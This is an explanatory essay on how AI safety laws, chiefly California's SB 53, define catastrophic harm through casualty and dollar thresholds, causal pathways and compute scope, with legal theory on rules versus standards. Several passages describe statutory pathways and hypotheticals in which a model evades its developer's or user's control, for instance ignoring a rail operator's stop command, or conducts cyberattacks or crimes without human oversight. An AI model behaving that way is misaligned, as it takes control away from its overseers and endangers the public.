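# Numeric and qualitative definitions of severe AI harm in national and state law

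## What a definition of severe harm does in an AI law

Since 2024 several governments have passed laws that address the gravest harms artificial intelligence might cause, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help or a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. The laws require companies to take steps such as assessing risks, publishing safety plans and reporting accidents to an agency. These duties cannot apply to every harm, because software gives people bad advice and loses them money every day, and an agency could do little with a report on each case. Drafters therefore have to include a severity definition, which states how grave a harm, or a risk of harm, must be before a duty, a report or a penalty applies.

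### What depends on the definition

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, shows how many duties can depend on one such definition. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and the law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States, "frontier" meaning the most advanced models. The full text, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the term "catastrophic risk" for harm above a set number of casualties or dollars. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk it finds in its internal use of its models. No frontier developer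 may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and the law protects safety staff from retaliation if they warn the authorities of a substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the legislature raised the casualty figure tenfold, all of these duties would cover fewer risks.

The definition also helps determine which events a developer must report. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and the term includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers lesser events, such as a loss of control of a model that causes bodily injury to one person. The threshold for reporting is therefore well below the statute's threshold for risk assessment.

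A legislature could go further and forbid the release of any model whose risk exceeds the threshold. SB 53 does not do this. It requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before deployment, but leaves the decision to deploy to the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), at least in the engrossed version that preceded the governor's signature, bars large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid the fee. The bar does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

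The remaining use is in setting penalties, where the word "severity" can mislead. SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to one million dollars per violation, depending on "the severity of the violation", which means how bad the breach was. A developer that never publishes its framework has broken the law even if its models have hurt nobody. In South Korea, by contrast, whether the regulator acts currently depends on actual harm. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, the Korean science ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, outside exceptional cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations.

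### The parts of a definition

Suppose a legislature enacted this (invented) sentence:

> A developer must report any foreseeable risk that its model will substantially contribute to the deaths of more than 20 people through contamination of a public water supply, unless the model only repeats information already printed in public manuals.

The clause sets the amount of harm at the death of more than 20 people. This threshold reflects a choice to count only deaths, and not financial losses or injuries, however many. A drafter could instead have written "serious loss of life", which would describe the harm qualitatively and leave the amount to judgment.

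Some definitions specify a causal pathway, the route by which the harm has to come about. For example, a clause limited to harm from contamination of a public water supply would not apply if a model brought down a power grid and 500 hospital patients died. SB 53 has three pathways, the first of which is expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other definitions cover harm by any route.

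The phrase "substantially contribute" sets how strong the causal link must be. A poisoner may have used the model to find the one step he could not work out himself, or only to correct the spelling in his notes, and the law has to distinguish these cases and those in between. California and Illinois both use "materially contribute" instead.

The word "foreseeable" sets the required likelihood. It excludes accidents that no reasonable person would have thought of, but it gives no probability, and a one-in-a-million event can be foreseeable. California's phrase, "foreseeable and material", also gives no figure.

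The last part of a definition is its exclusions, which remove harms that would otherwise qualify, usually because the drafters think the model made no real difference or because another law governs the conduct. SB 53 has an exclusion of the first kind for information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks), such as a public manual. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

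Only the first of these five parts contains a number, and the same is true of California's definition. A numeric law can therefore still be imprecise. A developer and a regulator who agree on what "more than 50 people" means can still disagree about whether the model materially contributed to the deaths, or whether the risk was material before they happened.

### Training compute and revenue as tests of who is covered

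The invented clause begins with "a developer" and does not state which developers it means. Real laws do, mostly with numbers that are easy to confuse with the ones that measure harm. SB 53 contains three dollar amounts, and only the $1 billion in property damage, which is part of the severity definition, measures harm. The $500 million in annual revenue is the threshold for counting as a "large frontier developer", which brings heavier duties. The $1 million is the maximum penalty.

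The best-known measure for deciding which models a law covers is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning. The EU AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much. Both figures are totals, but even specialist commentary can mistake them for speeds. Fine, in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, gives the European figure as operations per second.

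*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principles the legislature drew on for SB 53, treats a threshold as a simple rule for separating the regulated from the unregulated. It gives the example of US banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. The asset figure determines which banks get that supervision but does not measure the losses if one collapsed. The report distinguishes thresholds based on properties of the developer (such as headcount), cost, properties of the model (such as its score on a hacking benchmark) and impact (such as its number of users). It classes compute as a cost threshold. Compute measures an input to the model, while a count of deaths measures a result of its use.

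Legislatures still have a practical reason to use an input measure such as training compute. A developer can estimate compute when budgeting, before training starts, whereas it can test a model only once the model exists and observe effects on the public only after release. If a law requires precautions in advance, developers need to know beforehand whether it applies to them. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues therefore call compute an excellent initial filter and recommend complementing it with evaluations of a model's capabilities.

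*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus among researchers on how well compute thresholds track danger. Some defend the thresholds if legislators implement them well, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and some would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. One weakness is that a developer can use less compute in training and more when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers or reasons for longer. The second system would have the same capability but fall below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Verification is also weak. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the now-revoked US executive order on AI set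 up an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report.

The California legislature evidently knew that a model could fall below SB 53's scope figures and still cause harm that reaches its harm figures. It acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this may call for further legislation. In the whistleblower chapter, it kept the thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars but replaced "frontier model" with "foundation model", so that the same severity definition covers risks from models below 10^26 operations. The statute also provides for regular review of the scope figures but not the harm figures. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer",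 but not "catastrophic risk", as the definitions on which the department must advise every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

The EU comes closest to treating a compute threshold as a measure of severe risk, because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The figure is only a default, however. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that the European regulator may also consider other criteria, including benchmark results and the number of business users, and that a scientific panel can flag models that fall outside the numeric criteria. South Korea combines numeric and qualitative criteria in its duties for large-scale advanced systems, which depend on criteria such as 10^26 operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Its rules on high-impact AI are separate and depend on how people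 use a system.

### Three drafting styles and where the laws stand

Definitions of severe harm come in three broad styles. A numeric threshold is a count of casualties or a sum of money, such as California's thresholds of 50 people and one billion dollars. A qualitative definition uses words that require judgment, as the EU AI Act does when it describes systemic risk as large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under a domain list, AI counts as serious because of the field in which people use it. South Korea's "high-impact AI" category, for example, lists fields where a system may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The styles overlap, since "significantly" adds a qualitative test to the Korean list. The EU uses two of them, because its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, are based on a list.

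California, New York and Illinois have converged on a definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The Illinois governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's law was signed in December 2025 and amended the following March, according to the alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

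Congress could still change this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since outlined a version that would preserve more protective state laws, but has not released its full text. The Act had not become law as of December 1, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

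Brazil's bill has moved more slowly. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections. The bill was still waiting for a committee opinion on November 5, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), which was written by an automated newsroom but based on the Chamber of Deputies' record.

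| Jurisdiction | Law or bill | Style | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 | Numeric threshold | Vetoed in 2024 | Goodwin |
| California | SB 53 | Numeric threshold | In force since January 1, 2026 | Goodwin |
| New York | RAISE Act, as amended | Numeric threshold | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
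| Illinois | SB 315 | Numeric threshold | Signed; most provisions take effect January 1, 2027 | Wilson Sonsini |
| US Congress | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Unsettled during redrafting | Bill | Lau and colleagues |
| European Union | AI Act, systemic risk | Qualitative definition | In force | *Beyond Training* |
| European Union | AI Act, high-risk systems | Domain list | Act in force since August 2024; high-risk duties still phasing in | Fine |
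| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Domain list | In force since January 22, 2026; most fines deferred | International Trade Administration |
| Brazil | PL 2338/2023 | Domain list | Bill; passed the Senate, pending in the Chamber | The Rio Times |

### Predictability, enforceability and coverage

These definitions differ so much that comparing them requires common criteria. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposes three practical questions about scope thresholds: how early the quantity can be determined, how easily it can be measured, and whether an outsider can verify it. SB 53 adopted similar questions for the Department of Technology's yearly review. With some adjustment, they also work for definitions of severe harm, but those definitions require an additional question about substance.

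A definition is predictable if a party can tell in advance what counts as severe harm. Under the hypothetical clause, the maker of a chemistry assistant would have to know before launch whether its product carries a reportable risk to the water supply.

Enforceability is whether an authority can prove that the definition applies. After a poisoning, the state would have to show that it killed more than 20 people and that the model substantially contributed. Where a duty applies before any harm, the state would have to prove a foreseeable risk using documents mostly held by the developer. Self-assessment has a poor record. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points to an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies judged whether the rule covered them, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

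The substantive question is which grave harms the definition covers. The invented clause covers too few. It leaves out a contamination that kills exactly 20 people, one that blinds ten thousand and kills nobody, and every disaster that does not involve water. A drafter could include all of these by adding "or any other harm of similar gravity", but the chemistry company would then find it harder to know whether the clause applied to it, and the state would also have to prove that the harm was of similar gravity.

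## How precise a legal definition should be

A drafter choosing between "more than 20 people" and "harm of similar gravity" is choosing between a rule and a standard, an old problem in legal theory. A rule fixes what the law requires before anybody acts, while a standard leaves much of that open until an official or a judge applies it to a case. The *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2004), an online guide to legal concepts, illustrates the difference with two American judges who disagreed about drivers at railroad crossings. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the requirements of due care were clear enough there for courts to adopt a simple rule that drivers must stop and look. Benjamin Cardozo responded with situations in which a prudent driver would not do so.

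A numeric threshold for severe harm is close to Holmes's position, and a qualitative definition is close to Cardozo's. A domain list is a rule about which fields count, and a word such as "significantly" can add a standard to it.

A legal definition can be simple or detailed whether it uses numbers or words. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes when a law gets its content (before people act or afterwards) from how detailed that content is. A legislature could enact a complicated rule, such as a ten-page table that converts deaths, injuries and months without electricity into points. A court applying the words "serious harm" could decide to consider only deaths. People who complain that a casualty count is simplistic are therefore often objecting to its lack of detail, which a longer rule could also fix.

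Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, doubts that anyone can choose between rules and standards on technical grounds alone. He takes most of his examples from contract law and treats disputes about legal form and substance as aspects of a single conflict, which he traces through 150 years of moral, economic and political argument. The same doubt applies to AI laws, since someone who asks for a numeric definition may really want a law that covers less. But the form of a definition does not determine its reach. A threshold of five deaths would cover far more than a standard of "mass casualties", so a fair comparison of numeric and qualitative definitions has to hold reach roughly constant.

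### Transparency, accessibility and congruence

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) provides the most useful vocabulary for judging a definition, using the example of airline pilots. US aviation rules barred anyone over 60 from flying commercial aircraft, and Diver asks how else the regulator might have written the rule. He supposes that the regulator wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements, and he compares three drafts. The first sets the age limit at 60. The second bars any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables to disqualify pilots with particular combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

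Diver scores the drafts on three qualities. Transparency means that the words have a well-defined meaning that everyone in the audience accepts, and the age limit scores well on this. Accessibility means that people can apply the text to a real situation without much effort, and the tables do badly here. Congruence means that the results fit the policy behind them. The age limit fits poorly because it grounds many pilots who could safely continue and may let some keep flying who should stop.

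These qualities correspond fairly closely to the criteria for AI laws. A developer can predict how a transparent and accessible definition will apply, and a definition with good coverage is congruent. Enforceability has no exact counterpart among the three qualities, although transparent wording makes disputes cheaper to resolve.

Diver warns against judging a text by its wording alone. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague draft would be as transparent as the age limit. Applying the vague draft may also require as many separate inquiries as applying the tables, even though it looks easier because it contains a single question. "Serious harm" could be similarly hard to apply, since a safety team may have to argue for weeks about which injuries count and over what period.

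Diver suggests an experiment to measure all three qualities. A researcher gives a sample of the audience a set of hypothetical cases and asks them to apply the text. The share of answers that match what the rulemaker wanted measures congruence. Agreement among respondents measures transparency, and the time they take to answer measures accessibility. Diver considers such tests expensive and at best a proxy. They might cost less for frontier AI than for most subjects, because the audience is the safety and legal staff of a few companies. An agency could give thirty of these staff the same twenty accident descriptions and see how far they agreed on which were severe.

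The obvious fixes tend to shift the problem to another part of the rule. If the regulator keeps the age limit but exempts fit pilots, it has to define fitness, and Diver's candidate definitions all fail in some way. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and a test of lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes has little to do with flying. The regulator could instead keep "unreasonable risk" and add a list of factors such as age, alertness and experience, but Diver thinks such "laundry lists" add little transparency if nobody states what the factors mean or how much weight each gets.

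The same objection applies to a definition of serious harm that takes account of "the number of people affected, the duration and the reversibility". A developer would still not know whether a thousand brief illnesses outweigh three permanent injuries. Lists of domains mostly avoid this problem because each entry is sufficient by itself. If water supply is on the list, a system that controls one is covered, and nobody has to weigh water supply against another entry such as hiring. The problem returns if the entry also requires a "significant" effect.

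### The cost of writing and the cost of use

No draft is best on every measure, so Diver proposes comparing drafts by their total costs and benefits to society. He groups these under four headings, loosely adapted from Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974): how far people comply, how often the text covers the wrong cases, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply.

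Each heading can matter most in some area of law. Diver expects transparent rules where people can easily hide a violation, as with the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, because such rules leave less room for evasion. This is one argument for numeric definitions in frontier AI law, where developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. Agencies with many cases also tend to choose bright-line rules, because they don't have time to argue each case at length.

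Vague language usually takes less effort to write, particularly in a legislature, where members can agree on "serious harm" while disagreeing about how many deaths that means. Diver therefore expects bodies with many members to prefer open wording, especially if a smaller group will fill in the detail later. California, New York and Illinois nevertheless enacted nearly identical figures. One plausible reason is that a legislature can copy text already negotiated elsewhere, which makes agreement easier but also reproduces any mistakes in the original.

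Kaplow's comparison concerns who has to work out the content of the law, and how many times. With a rule, the lawmaker investigates the question once and puts the answer in the text. With a standard, each regulated party has to investigate it when deciding what to do, and a judge may have to investigate it again if there is a dispute. The total cost of either form is a sum:

> total cost = W + (n × A) + (m × J)

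W is the cost of writing the law. A is the cost of one act of advice, meaning one occasion on which a regulated party works out what the law requires, and n is the number of such occasions. J is the cost of adjudicating one dispute, and m is the number of disputes. A rule usually has a higher W than a standard, but a lower A and J. It is the cheaper form when its extra writing cost is smaller than what it saves in use:

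> W(rule) − W(standard) < n × [A(standard) − A(rule)] + m × [J(standard) − J(rule)]

If nobody consults the law, the right-hand side is zero and the work of writing a rule is wasted. As n and m grow, the savings eventually exceed any fixed cost of writing the rule.

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the comparison works for a definition of severe AI harm.

| Invented cost | Rule | Standard |
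|---|---|---|
| Writing the definition once (W) | $3 million | $500,000 |
| Working out what it means for one model release (A) | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Deciding one dispute after a catastrophe (J) | $500,000 | $2 million |

The rule costs $2.5 million more to write. It saves $80,000 at each release and $1.5 million in each dispute.

### Catastrophes are rare, but risk assessments are not

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a catastrophe, the kind of event these laws are about, leads to a court case over the next ten years. The expected number of disputes is then 0.1, and the expected saving from a precise rule is $150,000, far below the $2.5 million needed to recover the cost of drafting it. If only catastrophes are counted, the legislature should write "serious harm" and let a court work out the meaning if a case arises.

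But the duties in these laws mostly apply before any harm has occurred. A developer has to consult the definition each time it assesses a model, even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year. Over ten years they will carry out 400 assessments, and at a saving of $80,000 each, the rule saves $32 million. It would recover its drafting cost in about nine months, after 30 releases, so it would still be cheaper even if the legislature had to rewrite it every year.

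| What the legislature counts over ten years | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disputes only | $3.05 million | $0.70 million |
| Expected disputes and 400 releases | $11.05 million | $40.70 million |
| The same, if the rule saves only $5,000 per release | $41.05 million | $40.70 million |

The calculation is weakest in the last row, which assumes that the rule only slightly reduces the work of each assessment, and the advantage disappears. This assumption may be more realistic for some of the worst risks. A team assessing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen seldom has trouble deciding whether the result would be 40 deaths or 60. An outbreak might kill thousands of people or never begin, and the hard part is estimating how likely it is and how much the model contributes. A threshold of 50 deaths does not help with either estimate.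 It would save more work in assessing, for example, a model that runs equipment at a chemical plant, where engineers can estimate how many workers stand near each tank.

The 400 releases in the example may not require 400 separate pieces of legal advice, because a developer that has worked out what "serious" means can reuse the answer for its next model. If the answer holds for all its later releases, ten developers need only about ten pieces of advice, and the standard is cheaper again. The count of 400 is right only if each new model raises new questions about what the definition means. A model with new capabilities probably raises such questions, but a slightly faster version of last year's model probably does not.

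A qualitative standard for catastrophic harm will stay vague for longer than most standards, because courts interpret standards by deciding cases and catastrophes will produce few of them. Negligence law also began with an open phrase, "reasonable care", but courts have clarified it through many accident cases. Developers would keep paying for legal advice that improved little, unless a regulator issued guidance or courts decided cases in which a developer had done a poor assessment but no one was hurt.

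Diver's discussion of licensing also complicates the argument from frequency. He observes that policymakers write licensing criteria more loosely than prohibitions, and he thinks they have good reason to. Licensing officials have to predict future conduct, often in a large and complex matter such as whether to let a new competitor into a market, and a simple test is likely to predict wrongly. He expects the strongest pressure for precision where officials make many decisions of small individual importance, as with driving licences. A pre-release risk assessment is also a prediction about a complex matter, even when no authority has to approve the release. The example involves 40 assessments a year, far fewer than a state's driving tests, and each one may matter a great deal. Frequent use favours a rule for these assessments, but their complexity and high stakes favour a standard.

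How often a legal definition of severe AI harm is used depends on who uses it. A judge deciding on compensation or punishment after a disaster will need it rarely. Diver's analysis also points to a standard in this case, because only a small group of officials applies sanctioning rules, and only in the few cases where somebody has already established liability. An engineer who must report on every new model will use the definition routinely. A law that uses the same words for both purposes has to serve two users with opposite needs.

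### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Kaplow's sum, as written above, leaves out the harm done by wrong answers. A rule is over-inclusive if it applies to cases its purpose does not require, like the healthy pilot of 61, and under-inclusive if it misses cases its purpose does require, like the pilot of 58 with a failing heart. A threshold of more than 50 deaths is under-inclusive if the purpose is to prevent disasters in general, because an accident that kills 49 people is also a disaster.

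A standard can also produce these errors, because the people who apply it may misread it even if its wording matches its purpose perfectly. Diver describes a choice between the risk that the drafter of a precise text specifies the wrong thing and the risk that officials and companies misapply a vague one. A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to read "serious" narrowly, which can make the standard as under-inclusive as a badly chosen number.

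The cost of such mistakes can be larger than everything else in the calculation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rule omits a type of accident the standard would have covered, so a developer skips a precaution and the chance of a $5 billion disaster rises by one percentage point. This adds $50 million to the expected loss, while the rule's advantage in the middle row of the table is less than $30 million. Diver similarly expects lawmakers to choose flexible or intricate formulas over simple ones where misclassifying a case does great harm, and he cites the US Supreme Court's objection to rigid death penalty statutes.

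This is a good argument against a simple number, but it depends on the errors being equally hard to fix in another way, and for severity definitions they often are not. When a definition only triggers a report or an assessment, covering one case too many usually creates some extra paperwork, while missing one may lead to deaths. A legislature can therefore keep a numeric rule but set the number low. A threshold of ten deaths covers the accident that kills 49 and is still easy to apply. A low number works less well for harms that a death count leaves out, such as blindness, so the legislature has to cover those with another measure or a description in words.

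A low threshold also becomes less attractive as the legal consequences become more severe. If the definition determined whether a company could sell its product or whether an employee went to prison, wrongly including a case would be a serious error too. It would also be more important to give people fair warning of what the law covers. In American law, a statute that gives too little warning can be void for vagueness, and the EU principle of legal certainty addresses a similar concern.

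### Who fills in the meaning

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, thinks people often overstate the usual arguments for rules, which appeal to certainty and predictability. He sets those arguments aside and concentrates on rules as a way to allocate power. On this view, the legislature has to decide whom it trusts to determine what counts as severe.

When a law relies on self-assessment and defines severe harm with the word "serious", the developer's own staff are the first to interpret the word, and for most models nobody outside the company will check their reading. A court or an agency may eventually decide what the word means. A qualitative definition therefore gives the regulated companies a good deal of discretion, unless an agency reviews the assessments or publishes its own interpretation. A numeric definition lets the legislature set how much harm counts as severe, but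 it removes only part of this discretion, because the developer still has to decide how likely the harm is.

Braithwaite (2002), in *Rules and Principles*, argues that principles (broadly worded norms, similar to standards) can give more certainty than rules when the regulated matter is complex and changing. This may seem surprising, since most of the literature, including the *Legal Theory Lexicon*, treats certainty as the main advantage of rules.

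A set of rules can still become less certain as it grows. A regulator writes a clear rule, companies find a product that it does not mention, and the regulator adds another rule or an exception. After several rounds, each rule is still clear, but nobody can predict which one an inspector will apply to a new product. Diver similarly writes that greater transparency may eventually reduce compliance, because people can no longer find the provision that applies to them. A broad principle does not need amending for each new product, and people who work with it for years may come to agree on its meaning, as the imaginary pilots did with "unreasonable risk".

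Artificial intelligence is complex and changes quickly, but some parts of a severity definition are more stable than others. A count of 50 deaths will mean the same thing in 2040. The ways a model might cause those deaths are much less stable, and so is the amount of computing power that marks out a dangerous model. Braithwaite's argument is therefore a strong objection to lists of causal pathways and to scope thresholds based on compute, but a weak objection to the casualty count. It also applies to some extent to domain lists, because a legislature can list only the uses of AI it has thought of.

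A principle becomes predictable only when the people who use it share an understanding of it, so his argument may not yet apply to AI law. Airline safety officials have had decades of common practice to build that understanding. Frontier developers and their regulators began much more recently, and because the developers compete with each other, each has a reason to prefer the interpretation that burdens it least.

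### Why most definitions are mixtures

Legislatures seldom enact a pure rule or a pure standard, and the cost comparison helps explain why. Drafters can be precise about the parts of a definition that are easy to settle in advance and leave the rest open. Deaths are easy to count, so California uses a number for them. The required likelihood is much harder to fix, since few people could justify choosing one chance in ten thousand over one in five thousand, so the statute requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk. This mixture avoids a difficult negotiation, but developers have to decide what "material" means at every assessment.

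Other mixtures start from a standard. A law might require reports of "serious harm", and the regulator might then announce that it will treat any incident with more than ten hospital admissions as serious. If the announcement binds everyone, the standard has become a rule, and the agency has done the work of writing it. If the announcement is only guidance, a developer can still argue that an incident with eleven admissions was not serious because the patients had only minor symptoms. Schauer thinks much of law works like this. In his account of existing legal systems, which he calls presumptive positivism, officials apply a limited set of rules unless the reasons for departing from them are strong enough.

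Guidance also lets a legislature postpone some of the work of making a definition precise until more is known. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to frontier AI. They separate how specific a requirement should be from who should specify it, and consider both questions for nine safety practices, including model evaluations, information-sharing, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and monitoring misuse. A law can be more precise in some parts than in others. It could specify exactly when developers must report an accident but describe in broad terms how they should test a model.

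The title "From Principles to Rules" also describes an order in time. For a severity definition, that would mean enacting "serious harm" first and adding figures once regulators had seen enough assessments and near misses to choose them well. Until then, developers would keep paying more for legal advice under the standard than they would under a rule, and a regulator that receives few reports may never learn enough to write the rule. California instead put its harm figures in the statute before the first reports arrived. Its yearly review covers only the definitions of scope, which are the parts most likely to go out of date.

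## Casualty and dollar thresholds in California, New York, Illinois and Congress

California went through three versions of its severity definition before settling on 50 people and one billion dollars. The oldest is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in August 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. Its term "critical harm" covered damage of at least $500 million and "mass casualties", a phrase the bill did not define. A developer would have had to guess whether 15 deaths were enough and whether injured people counted.

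Either measure was sufficient if a model carried out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or committed a serious crime with limited human oversight, but only mass casualties counted for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A radiological device that closed a port and cost $10 billion to clean up, but injured few people, would have fallen outside the weapons clause, though the bill's residual clause for other grave harms might have covered it.

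### From 100 people to 50

SB 53, which followed in 2025, replaced "mass casualties" with a count. In July the threshold was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on the bill. The committee's analysis for a September hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), gives the threshold as more than 50, the number that became law. The billion-dollar threshold stayed the same, but most other parts of the definition changed.

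| Part of the definition | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
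| Adding up losses | May include a "series of cyberattacks" | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a weapon | Expert-level help with creation or release | Expert-level help with creation or release |
| Cyberattacks | Model attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions for doing so | Model conducts an attack or assists in one | Model conducts an attack with no meaningful human oversight |
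| Crimes by a model | Any crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evading control | No separate pathway | Included | Included |

Most of the changes between July and September narrowed the bill. The committee says they were meant to address opponents' concerns, and its list includes dropping mandatory independent audits, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Halving the casualty threshold instead broadened the bill to cover smaller disasters. The committee doesn't list this change, and its explanation of the bill's scope gives no reason for it. Supporters may have accepted narrower pathways in return for the lower threshold, but this is a guess.

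The lower casualty threshold probably makes little difference to the worst risks, since an epidemic that could kill 51 people could usually kill 101. It matters more for accidents that can harm only a limited number of people. The crash of a regional jet with 70 people on board could meet the threshold in the enacted law but not the one in the July text.

The change also raised the implied value of a casualty from about $10 million in the July text to about $20 million, because the definition now treats 50 casualties and one billion dollars as equally grave. US agencies that weigh safety rules against their costs commonly value a life at somewhat more than $10 million, so the July ratio was closer to their practice. The comparison is loose, because SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, and the legislature may never have calculated the ratio.

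Both committee analyses misleadingly summarize the threshold as a number of deaths, when serious injuries also count. An explosion that maims 51 people and kills nobody reaches it, and one that kills 20 and maims 31 presumably does too. The act does not define "serious injury", so someone applying the threshold may have to decide whether a broken arm or a month of breathing trouble qualifies.

SB 1047 would have raised its dollar threshold every year in line with inflation, but SB 53 has no such adjustment. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, SB 53's $1 billion threshold would fall to about $744 million in 2025 dollars by 2035 without any vote.

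### The conditions in California's definition

A large enough number of casualties does not by itself make a risk catastrophic under SB 53. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a risk qualifies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage or losses above $1 billion.
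- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carries out a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.
- No exclusion applies.

The definition covers only risks that pass every test. If the legislature lowered the casualty figure from 50 to 5, the other tests would not change, so a disaster that came about by an unlisted pathway would still not count.

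If a hospital chain let a frontier model set drug doses without a doctor's review, and a fault killed 80 patients in one night, the risk of that accident would fall outside the definition, even if the developer could easily have foreseen it. The model would not have helped anyone build a weapon or evaded control, since it was doing the job the hospital gave it. A human who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, but manslaughter is not on the list of crimes. SB 1047 might have covered the accident, because its list included crimes of gross negligence.

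The list of crimes became shorter in each version. The July text covered any serious or violent felony, which in California includes arson, but the enacted list leaves arson out. If an autonomous system burned down an empty $2 billion chip factory, the incident would qualify only if the system had used a cyberattack or evaded someone's control. The four remaining crimes also depend partly on the offender's state of mind. SB 53 compares the model with a human who did the same thing, but it does not specify what that human intended.

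The treatment of cyberattacks changed even more. Under SB 1047, a model that gave a person precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure could cause critical harm, and the July text of SB 53 covered a model that assisted in any cyberattack. The enacted law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a criminal gang chose every target and had a model write its malware, the attack would probably not qualify, even if it caused $2 billion in damage. Human direction would not exclude an incident in which the gang used the model's expert-level help to make a nerve agent.

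This gap fits poorly with the committee's own reasons for regulating cyberattacks. The committee notes that large attacks once required a skilled computer scientist, and that a frontier model can now write virus code and find weaknesses to exploit by itself. A model's ability to write virus code is dangerous when used by someone who supervises the model closely, and the enacted wording leaves out that situation.

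Evading control is the broadest of the three pathways because it requires neither a weapon nor a crime. If a model running a rail network ignored an operator's command to stop, and the resulting collision seriously injured 60 people, the incident could qualify. The statute does not specify how far a model must depart from instructions to have evaded control. The term might cover both a model that misunderstands a command and one that deliberately works around it.

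The causal test applies to the developer's conduct, including how it stores a model. If thieves copied a model from a poorly protected server and used it to make a weapon that killed people, that storage could have materially contributed to the deaths. SB 1047 used the phrase "caused or materially enabled". "Enabled" suggests that the attackers needed the model, while a model can contribute to an attack that would have succeeded without it, but later or on a smaller scale. Neither text defines its phrase, so the difference may matter less in court than the wording suggests.

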